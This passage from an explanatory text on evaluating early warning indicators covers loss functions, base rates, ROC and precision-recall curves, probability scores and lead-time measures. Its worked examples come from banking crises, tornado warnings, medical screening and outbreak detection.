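Requiring a noise-to-signal ratio below 1, the usual test of whether an indicator is informative, can therefore be far too lenient. When θ is below 0.5, usefulness is positive only if the ratio is below θ/(1 − θ), which is 0.43 at θ = 0.3. Of the 14 indicators whose original results Edison reprints, only the real exchange rate and, barely, exports would meet that limit. The others would fail at every threshold in the grid, because the published ratios are the lowest the search could find.

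Alessi and Detken found the same pattern in their data. At equal weights, their best indicator was the global private credit gap, which compares lending across the 18 countries with its trend. It gave an alarm in 82 per cent of the quarters before a costly boom and in 32 per cent of the others, for a usefulness of 0.25. At θ = 0.2, the best indicator was a measure of the global money supply, with rates of 38 and 6 per cent and a usefulness of only 0.03. At θ = 0.8, it was the deviation of a country's output from trend, with rates of 99 and 63 per cent and a usefulness of only 0.07. Some indicators had noise-to-signal ratios as low as 0.12 at θ = 0.2, which is excellent by the standards of earlier studies, but they were hardly better than having no indicator.

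Alessi and Detken think central bankers' θ is realistically below 0.5, though they allow that the financial crisis of the time may have raised it. A central bank that misses a boom can still soften the slump with low interest rates and emergency lending. If it acts on a false alarm, the public will blame it for ending a harmless boom. Even acting on a correct alarm brings little credit, because nobody sees the slump it prevented. The last two reasons concern the central bank's reputation more than the cost to the public. A government that had to pay for rescuing the banks might well choose a higher θ.

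### Adding the base rate

The weight θ applies to two rates, which are calculated over very different numbers of quarters when crises are rare. If one quarter in ten lies inside a warning window, there are nine quiet quarters for every pre-crisis one. Equal weights then make one missed quarter count as much as nine quarters of false alarm, or nineteen if the base rate is 5 per cent.

Sarlin, in *On policymakers' loss function and the evaluation of early warning systems*, puts the base rate into the formula so that the weight applies to single errors. With P for the base rate and μ (mu) for the weight on a missed period, the loss is

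loss = μ × P × (1 − hit rate) + (1 − μ) × (1 − P) × false-alarm rate

If μ is 0.8, one missed period adds as much to the loss as four periods of false alarm, whatever the base rate. Always giving an alarm now produces a loss of (1 − μ)(1 − P), and never giving one produces a loss of μP. Usefulness is again the smaller of these two losses minus the indicator's own loss. Sarlin also divides it by the usefulness of a perfect indicator, which gives the relative usefulness that Behn and colleagues reported.

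The two versions are closer than they look. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing Policymakers' Loss Functions in Crisis Prediction*, show that they lead to the same threshold whenever

θ = μP / [μP + (1 − μ)(1 − P)]

Researchers often set μ near the share of quiet periods, which is about 0.8 in most samples, and θ near 0.5. The two settings are equivalent under this formula.

In *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems* (2014), Alessi and Detken object to the change, arguing that results with the base rate included are not robust to small changes in the weight and that the formula is hard to use for policy. With a base rate of 5 per cent, μ values of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 convert to θ values of 0.32, 0.5 and 0.84, so a small change in μ can move the best threshold a long way.

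But those values of μ also represent very different judgements. A missed period counts 9 times as much as a false alarm at 0.90, 19 times at 0.95 and 99 times at 0.99. Someone who sets θ to 0.5 makes the same kind of judgement implicitly, and that judgement changes with the base rate. For rare events, it seems safer to state the weight given to a single error of each type and accept that the answer is sensitive to it.

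Stating the loss this way can also make the search for a threshold unnecessary. Suppose a model gives the probability p that a crisis will follow within the warning window. Giving no alarm has an expected loss of μp, and giving one has an expected loss of (1 − μ)(1 − p). The alarm has the lower expected loss when p is above 1 − μ, so someone with a μ of 0.8 should act on any probability above 20 per cent. Sarlin and von Schweinitz recommend fixing the threshold this way beforehand. If the threshold is instead chosen by searching past data, it shifts as new data arrive, so a country can go into alarm even though its own risk has not changed. However, their rule needs probabilities that are right on average, which are hard to obtain from a few dozen crises.

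### Choosing between two indicators

The choice between the credit-to-GDP gap and the household debt service ratio depends heavily on the weight. Aldasoro and colleagues compare the two indicators on a common sample of 19 crises, again using thresholds of 9 for the credit gap and 1.4 for the debt service ratio. The credit gap caught 78.9 per cent of the crises with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.326, and multiplying these two figures gives a false-alarm rate of 25.7 per cent. The debt service ratio caught 68.4 per cent with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.227, which gives a false-alarm rate of 15.5 per cent.

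With equal weights, the credit gap's loss is 0.5 × 0.211 + 0.5 × 0.257, or 0.23. The same formula gives the other losses.

| Weight on misses (θ) | Loss, credit-to-GDP gap | Loss, household debt service ratio | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | Debt service ratio |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.24 | Nearly tied |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.27 | Credit gap |

The ranking changes at a θ of about 0.49. The debt service ratio ranks well ahead on the noise-to-signal ratio alone, but a supervisor who most fears missing a crisis should prefer the credit gap.

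The base rate can also reverse the ranking. Suppose a supervisor considers a missed quarter four times as bad as a quarter with a false alarm, so μ is 0.8. If 10 per cent of quarters lie inside warning windows, the equivalent θ is 0.31 and the debt service ratio is better. If 25 per cent do, θ is 0.57 and the credit gap is better. This calculation is approximate because Aldasoro and colleagues count hits by crisis, while Sarlin's formula uses counts by period.

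The differences are also small for such a short record. The credit gap caught 15 of the 19 crises and the debt service ratio caught 13. At equal weights, catching one more crisis would lower an indicator's loss by 0.026, more than fifteen times the difference between the two indicators' losses. Twelve of the 19 crises were part of the global financial crisis, so the sample contains fewer than 19 independent tests.

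Both thresholds also come from the two-thirds rule, and neither minimises the loss at any of these weights. A supervisor with a θ of 0.7 might do better with a lower threshold for either indicator, and the ranking could then change again. A fair comparison needs each indicator's hit rate and false-alarm rate at every threshold, which a ROC curve plots.

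## Comparing indicators with ROC curves, and reading an alarm when events are rare

A ROC curve plots an indicator's hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name that the BIS's *Evaluating EWIs with the AUC* (2014) traces to the analysis of radar signals in the Second World War.

### Building the curve

The invented record of 300 months, used above to compare thresholds, gives five points on an ROC curve. Two more points need no data, because an indicator that never gives an alarm has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of zero, and for one that always gives an alarm both rates are 100 per cent.

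| Share of months in alarm | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| 1% | 0% | 5% | Vertical |
| 10% | 5% | 30% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 12.5% | 50% | 2.7 |
| 40% | 31.3% | 75% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 52.5% | 90% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |

The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate and the vertical axis shows the hit rate. The slope is how many percentage points the hit rate rises for each point the false-alarm rate rises as the threshold loosens. Between the second and third rows, the hit rate rises five points for each extra point of false alarms, but by the last row it rises only a fifth of a point.

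The curve of a perfect indicator goes straight up the left-hand side and then along the top. If an indicator is unrelated to the event, its hit rate and false-alarm rate rise at the same pace and the curve is the diagonal. With few events, the curve is a staircase. Aldasoro and colleagues' curve for the United Kingdom has only three heights, 0, 50 and 100 per cent, because there were only two crises to detect.

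The same graph also shows the noise-to-signal ratio. A straight line from the bottom left corner to any point on the curve has a slope equal to the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. To apply their two-thirds rule, Aldasoro and colleagues choose the point with the steepest line among those with a hit rate of at least 66 per cent.

The area under the curve, or AUC, reduces the graph to one number. It is 0.5 for the diagonal, 1 for a perfect indicator and, with straight lines joining the points, 0.78 for the invented record. *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* (2024) gives a more intuitive reading of the AUC, as the probability that a positive case ranks above a negative one. In the invented record, the indicator would be higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis month than in a randomly chosen quiet month about 78%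 of the time. An AUC well below 0.5 means that the indicator tends to fall before events, so the alarm should go off at low values instead.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) report in *Failing Banks* that models predicting national financial crises from growth in credit and asset prices typically have an AUC between 0.65 and 0.75. Their own model, which predicts the failure of individual American banks within a year, has an AUC of about 0.95.

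### Leaving the costs out

Drehmann and Juselius (2014), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, preferred the AUC because the costs and benefits of acting against a credit boom are hard to assess. A loss function needs a weight for misses, and the noise-to-signal ratio implies one. The AUC requires no assumption about the costs of error, so people who disagree about those costs can still agree on which indicator has the larger area. Drehmann and Juselius found that, by their criteria, the credit-to-GDP gap and the debt service ratio consistently did better than the other indicators they tested.

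The BIS describes the AUC as the average gain over an uninformative indicator across all possible preferences. But a supervisor has only one set of preferences, and much of the average comes from thresholds that no supervisor would use. In the invented record, more than half of the area lies under the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is above 52.5 per cent, so an indicator could gain a lot of area there without becoming more useful.

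### Putting the costs back

Choosing a threshold on the curve requires four quantities: the probability p of the event, its cost C, the cost R of acting, and the share φ of the event's cost that acting prevents. Someone who does not act loses C if the event comes and nothing otherwise. Someone who acts loses R either way, plus (1 − φ)C if the event comes. Acting before an event therefore saves φC − R, while acting in a quiet period wastes R.

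Now loosen the threshold slightly, so that the hit rate rises by ΔH and the false-alarm rate by ΔF. The expected gain is p × ΔH × (φC − R), and the expected extra cost is (1 − p) × ΔF × R. It pays to go on loosening for as long as the gain exceeds the cost. The best threshold is where the two are equal, which gives the condition of Drehmann and Juselius:

ΔH / ΔF = (1 − p)/p × R/(φC − R)

The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve. Suppose acting costs 1, the event costs 20 and acting prevents half of that loss, so a timely action saves a net 9. When the event has a probability of 10 per cent, the required slope is 9 × 1/9, or 1. At 1 per cent, it is 99 × 1/9, or 11. The table shows the best of the five thresholds for these costs, assuming the curve stays the same as the event becomes rarer.

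| Probability of the event | Required slope | Best hit rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 90% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 75% | 31.3% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 3% | 3.6 | 30% | 5% |
| 1% | 11.0 | 5% | 0% |

Thresholds should be stricter when events are rarer, because there are more quiet periods in which to act needlessly. The same rule applies in medicine. The National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* works through a test for a slow-growing cancer, in which early detection adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away a twentieth of a year. If 10 per cent of the people screened have the disease, the best point on the curve has a slope of 0.9, with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 17 per cent. If 1 per cent have it, the best slope is 9.9, and the hit rate drops to 42 per cent and the false-alarm rate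 to 1 per cent.

The rule holds only if the costs stay the same, and rarer events often cost more. An event with a probability of 1 per cent and a cost of 200 has a required slope of 1, and so does an event with a probability of 10 per cent and a cost of 20. The required slope also depends on how much of the damage acting prevents. If acting prevented a tenth of the damage instead of half, the required slope for the more common event would rise from 1 to 9. If φC is less than R, acting costs more than it saves even when the crisis is certain.

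Many researchers leave the costs out here as well and choose the threshold that maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This difference is called Youden's index, and on a smooth curve it is largest where the slope is 1. Maximising it is the same as minimising Alessi and Detken's loss with θ at 0.5, so the implied cost of a miss again changes with the base rate, as *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out.

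With the same costs, an ordinary indicator may be worth little when events are rare. At a probability of 10 per cent, someone who never acts has an expected loss of 2 per period, and acting on the best threshold reduces it by 0.39, or about a fifth. At 1 per cent, the expected loss is 0.2 and the best threshold reduces it by 0.0045, or about 2 per cent. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015) describes this as the central difficulty of the field, since an imperfect model can easily do worse than predicting the common outcome every time.

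### When two curves cross

If one indicator's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, it is the better choice however you weigh missed events against false alarms. But curves often cross, and then the indicator with the larger AUC can be the less useful one.

Suppose that a second indicator detects only one type of crisis. It gives an alarm in 30 per cent of pre-crisis months, with no false alarms, but cannot distinguish the other pre-crisis months from normal ones. Its AUC is 0.65, well below the 0.78 of the indicator in the invented record. The table compares the expected saving per period from this narrow indicator and the original, broad one, each at its best threshold, again with an action that costs 1 and prevents half the damage.

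| Probability of the event | Cost of the event | Required slope | Saving, broad indicator | Saving, narrow indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 20 | 11 | 0.0045 | 0.027 |
| 1% | 200 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The broad indicator is better in the first and last rows, as expected from its AUC, but in the middle row the narrow indicator saves six times as much. The choice depends on whether the costs put the best threshold at the strict end of the curve, where the narrow indicator is stronger. Rarity alone does not determine the choice, because the event is equally rare in the last two rows and a different indicator is better in each.

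### How likely an alarm is to be right

An ROC curve doesn't show the base rate, so it looks the same whether one period in ten precedes a crisis or one in a thousand. But at the same hit and false-alarm rates, an alarm is much less likely to be correct when crises are rarer.

The household debt service ratio had the lowest noise-to-signal ratio of any single indicator in the BIS tests, at 0.187. It caught 68.4 per cent of crises, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 12.8 per cent (0.187 × 68.4). Aldasoro and colleagues count hits by crisis, but the calculation below uses 68.4 per cent as the share of pre-crisis quarters with an alarm. This simplification overstates the indicator's performance, because an alarm in a single quarter is enough to count a crisis as caught.

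| Share of quarters that precede a crisis | Correct alarms per 1,000 quarters | False alarms per 1,000 quarters | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68 | 115 | 37% |
| 1% | 7 | 127 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 0.7 | 128 | 0.5% |

The number of correct alarms falls tenfold from each row to the next, while the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all quarters are quiet in every row.

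Odds give a quicker way to calculate the last column. An alarm multiplies the odds of a crisis by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, a ratio of about 5.3 here. This multiplier depends on the indicator and its threshold, while the starting odds depend on how often crises occur. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the odds go from 1 to 9 before the alarm to 5.3 to 9 after it, which is a probability of 37 per cent.

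Aldasoro and colleagues describe the household result as "one false crisis call for every five correct ones". This description confuses a ratio of two rates with a ratio of two counts, and is true only if pre-crisis and quiet quarters are equally common. If 10 per cent of quarters are pre-crisis, there are about 1.7 false alarms for every correct one, and if 1 per cent are, there are more than 18.

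In the same article, they also warn against inferring from the 66 per cent of crises that followed an alarm that the chance of a crisis after an alarm is 66 per cent. Their rule of thumb for that chance is about 50 per cent, though they add that it depends much more on the sample than their thresholds do. With the multiplier of 5.3, a 50 per cent chance corresponds to a base rate of about 16 per cent. That base rate is plausible for a country with a crisis every 20 years or so and a three-year warning window, but the 50 per cent figure would not carry over to a rarer event.

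The simplification about hit rates also affects the chance that an alarm is right. At a base rate of 10 per cent, that chance would be 28 per cent instead of 37 if the ratio were in alarm in only 45 per cent of pre-crisis quarters.

When events are rare, most alarms can be false even if the ROC curve is excellent. In Correia and colleagues' data for 1959 to 2024, about 0.3 per cent of American banks fail each year. Their model can identify 92 per cent of the failures with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Among 100,000 banks observed for a year, it would correctly flag about 310 failures and wrongly flag almost 10,000 survivors, so about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct. For 1863 to 1934, the model is weaker, with an AUC of 0.86 and a hit rate of 67 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. Yet about 5 per cent of its alarms would be correct, because banks failed more than twice as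 often in that period.

A stricter threshold makes an alarm more likely to be correct, but it also misses more events. Correia and colleagues find that modern banks in the worst 5 per cent on two measures, insolvency risk and dependence on expensive funding, have a 27 per cent chance of failing within three years, compared with about 1 per cent for the average bank. In the cancer example, if only 1 per cent of people had the disease, fewer than 5 per cent of positive results would be correct at the looser threshold. The stricter threshold would raise this to about 30 per cent, but it finds 42 per cent of the cancers instead of 80 per cent.

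An alarm that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. With the costs defined above, acting is worthwhile when the chance of the event is greater than R/(φC). For an event that costs 20, this threshold is 10 per cent, so a supervisor should ignore an alarm with a 5 per cent chance of being right. For an event that costs 200, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the same alarm justifies action.

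An inexpensive second check can also follow the alarm, before any costly response. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend using their indicators only as a first step towards closer analysis. If that analysis were as informative as the household ratio and its errors were independent of the first alarm's, a positive result would raise the chance of a crisis from 5 to about 22 per cent. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because both checks examine the same credit boom.

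### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve, unlike a ROC curve, depends on the base rate. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, or one minus the false-alarm share, and recall is another name for the hit rate. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. The next table gives both for the invented record, in which 20 per cent of months precede a crisis, and for the same hit rates and false-alarm rates at a base rate of 1 per cent.

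| Hit rate | Share of alarms correct, base rate 20% | Share of alarms correct, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 60% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 2.4% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 20% | 1% |

The two columns have the same ROC curve but clearly different precision-recall curves. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead when events are rare, because readers misinterpret a low false-alarm rate. *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* likewise notes that an AUC of 0.9 can accompany a precision of only 0.3 and a recall of 0.1.

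The area under a precision-recall curve is harder to interpret than the AUC because an uninformative indicator scores the base rate instead of 0.5. Correia and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the area by the base rate. Their model's area is about 13 times the failure rate in the earlier period and over 70 times in the modern one. Without this division, the areas would be roughly 0.1 and 0.24, which look poor next to AUCs of 0.85 and 0.95.

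A precision-recall area is hard to interpret without the base rate, because an uninformative index would score an area roughly equal to the base rate. *ASRI* (2026), which proposes an index of systemic risk in cryptocurrency markets, reports an AUC of 0.866 and a precision-recall area of 0.298 for crises within 30 days. An area of 0.298 would be about six times the score of an uninformative index if 5 per cent of the days lay inside warning windows, but only one and a half times if 20 per cent did. A researcher can also raise the area just by choosing a longer warning window, since this raises the base rate.

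McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the precision-recall area is not, in general, a better score than the ROC area for rare events. Many researchers conclude that it is. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make it.

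Their argument is based on how each area penalises ranking mistakes. The months of a record can be ranked by the value of the indicator, from highest to lowest. A mistake is a quiet month ranked directly above a pre-crisis month, and swapping the two corrects it. In a record with 60 pre-crisis and 240 quiet months, every such correction raises the AUC by the same amount, 1/14,400. The precision-recall area rises by about 0.008 if the swap is at the top of the ranking, but by only 0.00003, about 300 times less, if the swap moves the 54th pre-crisis month from 181st place to 180th.

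The precision-recall area mainly rewards getting the highest values right, which suits someone who will act on only a few alarms and needs those few to be correct. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing molecules for expensive drug trials. They recommend the AUC when misses are the more harmful error, as in early cancer screening, and when nobody knows how harmful each error is. The choice between the two measures does not depend on how rare the event is.

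For example, at a base rate of 1 per cent, the broad and narrow indicators have precision-recall areas of about 0.09 and 0.32, so the narrow one ranks well ahead. That ranking is right if the event costs 20 but wrong if it costs 200. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the areas are about 0.34 and 0.42. The narrow indicator still ranks first, although the broad one saves more if the event costs 20.

McDermott and colleagues also object that when events are much more common in one of two groups in a population, choosing models by the precision-recall area tends to improve the ranking within that group and neglect the other. In one of their simulations, with base rates of 5 and 1 per cent, this made the model worse for the group with fewer events. If records are pooled across countries, a crisis indicator selected this way could work best for the countries that have crises most often.

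A measured precision-recall curve is also an imprecise estimate of the true one, especially in small samples with rare events (*Resolving power*, 2023). The *ASRI* figures, for example, come from only four crises. In the invented record, the first row's perfect precision is based on three months of alarm, all correct. One additional false alarm would have cut it to 75 per cent at a base rate of 20 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a false-alarm rate of one month in 240 would cut it to 11 per cent.

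### Probability scores

ROC and precision-recall curves depend only on how an indicator ranks the periods. If a model's probabilities were all twice as high as they should be, neither curve would change. But a supervisor who acts whenever the model's probability of a crisis is above 10 per cent would then be acting whenever the true chance is above 5 per cent. Checking whether the probabilities are accurate requires a different kind of score.

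The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not.

When events are rare, almost any cautious forecast has a good Brier score. If 1 per cent of periods precede a crisis, forecasting 1 per cent every time scores 0.0099, and forecasting zero every time scores 0.01. The useful figure is therefore the improvement over always forecasting the base rate. Suppose a supervisor forecasts the correct probability of a crisis according to whether the household debt service ratio has raised an alarm. At a base rate of 10 per cent, the correct probabilities are 37 per cent after an alarm and 4 per cent otherwise, and using them improves the score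 by 19 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the improvement is less than 3 per cent.

The Brier score is also insensitive to differences between small probabilities. If a crisis happens after one model gave it a 1 per cent chance and another gave it 0.1 per cent, their scores for that period are 0.980 and 0.998. But someone who would lose 200 in a crisis, and for whom acting is worthwhile when its probability is above 1 per cent, needs to know which forecast is nearer the truth.

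The logarithmic score separates them better. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, so the two models score 4.6 and 6.9. A model that gave the event zero probability receives an infinite penalty. But a single event can dominate the result. With one event in 1,000 periods and a constant forecast of 0.1 per cent, that event contributes nearly nine-tenths of the total score.

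Neither score can make up for a shortage of events. Suppose a researcher wants to check whether crises follow forecasts of 1 per cent about 1 per cent of the time. If they do, even 300 independent forecasts of this kind would be followed by only about three crises on average.

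## Measuring lead time against false alarms

The scores described so far give equal credit to an alarm raised just before the warning window closes and one raised two years earlier. How early an alarm must come depends on what the user has to do next, and the user can work that out before looking at any indicator.

### How much warning the user needs

Delays account for most of the lead time that the countercyclical capital buffer requires. The data take one or two quarters to arrive, the authority may watch the trend for another one or two before acting, and banks get four quarters to raise the capital. These delays add up to six to eight quarters. *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (Drehmann and Juselius, 2012), an early draft of their work on evaluating indicators, similarly estimates that a signal should come at least one and a half to two years before a crisis.

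This sum leaves out the time higher capital requirements take to affect lending. Coudert and Idier (2017) expect some delay there too, and want forecasts that reach at least one to three years ahead. They also warn that raising the buffer just before a crisis would make things worse for the banks. Acting on a late alarm may therefore do more harm than ignoring it.

A researcher can easily overstate the lead time by dating an alarm to the period the data describe. If the figures for March come out in September, an alarm based on them begins in September. Indicators that switch on and off cause a similar problem, because authorities tend to wait for a persistent signal. In the invented record with an event in month 50, the 36-month window gave a lead time of 30 months, counted from a brief alarm in month 20. An authority that waited for six months of continuous alarm would not have acted until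 month 46, four months before the event.

### Why an average lead time misleads

Suppose that three indicators each have a record of ten crises, and that the authority needs 18 months' warning.

| Indicator | Lead times | Average, crises with an alarm | Average, misses counted as zero | Share of crises warned of at least 18 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 months before four crises, no alarm before six | 48.0 | 19.2 | 40% |
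| B | 20 months before seven, 6 months before two, no alarm before one | 16.9 | 15.2 | 70% |
| C | 17 months before all ten | 17.0 | 17.0 | 0% |

Averaging lead time only over crises with an alarm makes A look far better than the others, although it missed six crises out of ten. Any average should at least count each miss as a lead time of zero, which corrects most of this. But B still comes last, even though it gives the authority enough time in more crises than A and C together. A's extra 30 months before four crises cannot make up for the six it missed, and C is always a month too late. The useful figure is the share of all events that had at least the required warning, shown in the last column.

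If the researcher publishes the whole distribution as a curve showing the share of events warned of at least one month ahead, two months ahead and so on, each user can find the figure they need. For B, the curve starts at 90 per cent, drops to 70 per cent after six months and reaches zero after 20. The researcher also needs to report the false-alarm rate beside the curve, because lowering the threshold can raise the whole curve.

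Some studies still leave misses out when they measure lead time. *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records to Enhance Biosurveillance* (2025) reports average lead times from 2.5 days for shigellosis to more than three weeks for syphilis, with only 12 false alarms in nine years. These averages include only outbreaks with a positive lead time. Mumps and rubella syndrome had detectable outbreaks but no positive lead times, so they do not lower any average. The Brazilian study *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks* likewise measures timeliness only for warnings that it could link to an outbreak, so that figure has to be read alongside its hit rate.

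Counting misses as zero produces an average that can change for two quite different reasons. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, show this with 31 years of American warnings. Until 2007, the official lead time was zero for any tornado without a warning and for any whose warning came after it had touched down. The official average was therefore

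average lead time = share of tornadoes warned of in advance × average lead time of those tornadoes

Forecasters warned of 26 per cent of tornadoes in advance in 1986 and 70 per cent in 2011. The average lead time for those tornadoes was 18.8 minutes over the whole period, with no significant trend. The official figure is the product of the two, so it rose from about 5 minutes to about 13. It rose because forecasters gave about the same notice for a much larger share of tornadoes, though a reader could easily take it to mean that warnings came much earlier.

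In 2012, both the share of tornadoes warned of in advance and the average lead time of those warnings fell. The National Weather Service cut the usual length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30, and forecasters seem to have become stricter about issuing them, in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the tornadoes of 2011. From 2012 to 2016, they warned of about 53 per cent of tornadoes in advance, by 15.6 minutes on average, and the false-alarm share also fell. Brooks and Correia find that the results for these years lie on roughly the same ROC curve as before, at a stricter threshold, so the forecasters' skill had probably not changed. Their model suggests that, around this point on the curve, lowering the false-alarm share by one percentage point lowers the hit rate by about two.

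The official definition has since become harder to interpret. The Weather Service now divides each tornado into one-minute segments and averages the lead time over them. The IDA review, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025), describes a 16-minute tornado near Dallas for which the warning came seven minutes after touchdown. Its lead time was zero under the old definition but is 2.65 minutes under the new one, because places further along the track did get up to nine minutes' notice. But public documents continued to describe the official figure as the time between the warning and the tornado, and on that definition it was 12 per cent too high.

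The new average also rises when tornadoes last longer. If the warning precedes the tornado, each extra minute on the ground adds 30 seconds to the lead time, even though the forecaster has done nothing differently. Because weaker tornadoes make up 97 per cent of the total, the average doesn't show that the Weather Service has met its lead-time goal for the most destructive ones since 2008.

Setting a required time avoids most of these problems. Brooks and Correia cite research suggesting that increasing lead time to about 15 minutes reduces deaths, but that further increases bring little or no benefit. The share of tornadoes with at least 15 minutes' warning would therefore be more informative than either average. Public-health agencies already use such a measure, the 7-1-7 target. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response* (2025), a study of the 2023 Marburg virus outbreak in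 Tanzania, counts detection as timely if it comes within seven days of the first patient's symptoms, and notification as early if it follows within 24 hours. The final seven days of the target are for the initial response. Each outbreak either meets a limit or misses it, so very fast detection of one outbreak cannot offset slow detection of another.

### One AUC for each quarter

Economists can include timing in a ROC analysis by calculating a separate AUC for each quarter before a crisis. To find the AUC six quarters ahead, for example, they compare the indicator's values six quarters before each crisis with its values in quiet periods, and ignore the rest of the warning window. Aldasoro and colleagues did this for each of the twelve quarters before a crisis. The table gives some of their results.

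| Indicator | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 6 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Total debt service ratio | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Household debt service ratio | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Property price gap | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Cross-border claims relative to GDP | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
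| Foreign currency debt relative to GDP | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The total debt service ratio is the best indicator one quarter ahead, but its AUC falls from 0.84 to 0.69 as the horizon lengthens, while the AUC of the credit-to-GDP gap stays between 0.75 and 0.81. Only horizons of six quarters or more matter for the capital buffer, and the credit-to-GDP gap scores slightly higher at all of them. This advantage is too small to decide between the two indicators, because each AUC depends on at most one value per crisis and the differences are not statistically significant.

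Foreign currency debt is the wrong indicator for setting the buffer. Its AUC is a respectable 0.73 in the last quarter before a crisis, but at six quarters it is not significantly better than chance, and at eight it is below 0.5. By the time it becomes informative, it is too late for the authority to raise the buffer. It might still help someone who can act within months, such as a supervisor checking whether banks hold enough cash.

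Property prices show the opposite pattern. They are most informative about two years before a crisis and unreliable in the final year, because they usually slow or fall before the crisis begins. An official who sees a high property gap begin to close cannot tell whether the danger is passing or a crisis is near. Aldasoro and colleagues' combined rule therefore counts property prices as high if they were high at any time in the previous three years, even if they have since fallen.

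A single AUC for the whole window can hide these patterns and inflate the score. Drehmann and Juselius first used a five-year window and found an AUC of 0.93 for the credit gap and 0.75 for economic growth. When they scored each quarter separately, the credit gap's AUC never exceeded 0.84. Growth was essentially uninformative in almost every quarter, and they concluded that its earlier score was an artefact of the long window.

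The way of counting probably explains this. If researchers pooled all the pre-crisis quarters and counted each one separately, the AUC would be an average of the quarterly figures and could not exceed the highest of them. It can if an alarm in any of the 20 quarters counts as catching the crisis. An indicator that gave an alarm at random in 10 per cent of quarters would then catch 88 per cent of crises (1 − 0.9²⁰), with a false-alarm rate of only 10 per cent. Across all thresholds, its AUC would be about 0.95. Real indicators move slowly, so their alarms come in runs and they gain less from chance. But whenever hits are counted by event and false alarms by period, an uninformative indicator no longer scores 0.5. Researchers should compare the indicator with random alarms of the same frequency and typical length, on both AUC and the share of events with enough warning.

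### Plotting delay against false alarms

Outbreak researchers usually show how detection delay depends on false alarms with an activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC) curve. It plots the average number of days to detection against the false-alarm rate, often measured in false alarms per year. A lower curve is better because it means faster detection at the same false-alarm rate.

Jiang and colleagues explain how to construct a curve of average detection delay against false-alarm rate. The researcher runs the detector on health records that contain no known outbreak and counts each day on which its score exceeds a given threshold as a false alarm. The researcher then adds the cases of a simulated outbreak to the records and finds the first day of the outbreak on which the score exceeds the same threshold. Repeating this for many simulated outbreaks gives the average delay. The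 false-alarm rate and the average delay give one point on the curve, and other thresholds give the rest.

A missed outbreak has no detection date, so the researcher has to assign it a delay. Researchers usually count the outbreak's full length, plus an optional penalty. Suppose a detector finds eight of ten 30-day outbreaks after five days each and misses the other two. Leaving out the misses gives an average delay of 5 days, counting them as 30 days each gives 10, and adding a 30-day penalty to each miss gives 16. With no penalty, missing an outbreak scores hardly worse than finding it on its last day. Readers need to know the penalty before they compare curves from different studies.

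The standard curve also assumes that every alarm starts a new investigation. Jiang and colleagues' generalised AMOC curve replaces this assumption with whatever rule the investigators follow. If they act only after the score exceeds the threshold on two consecutive days, the researcher counts false alarms and measures delays from the second day. If they ignore repeated alarms about an incident they have already investigated, the repeats no longer count as false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, three data errors each set off alarms on two consecutive days. These would count as six false alarms on the standard curve, but most investigators would have investigated only three times.

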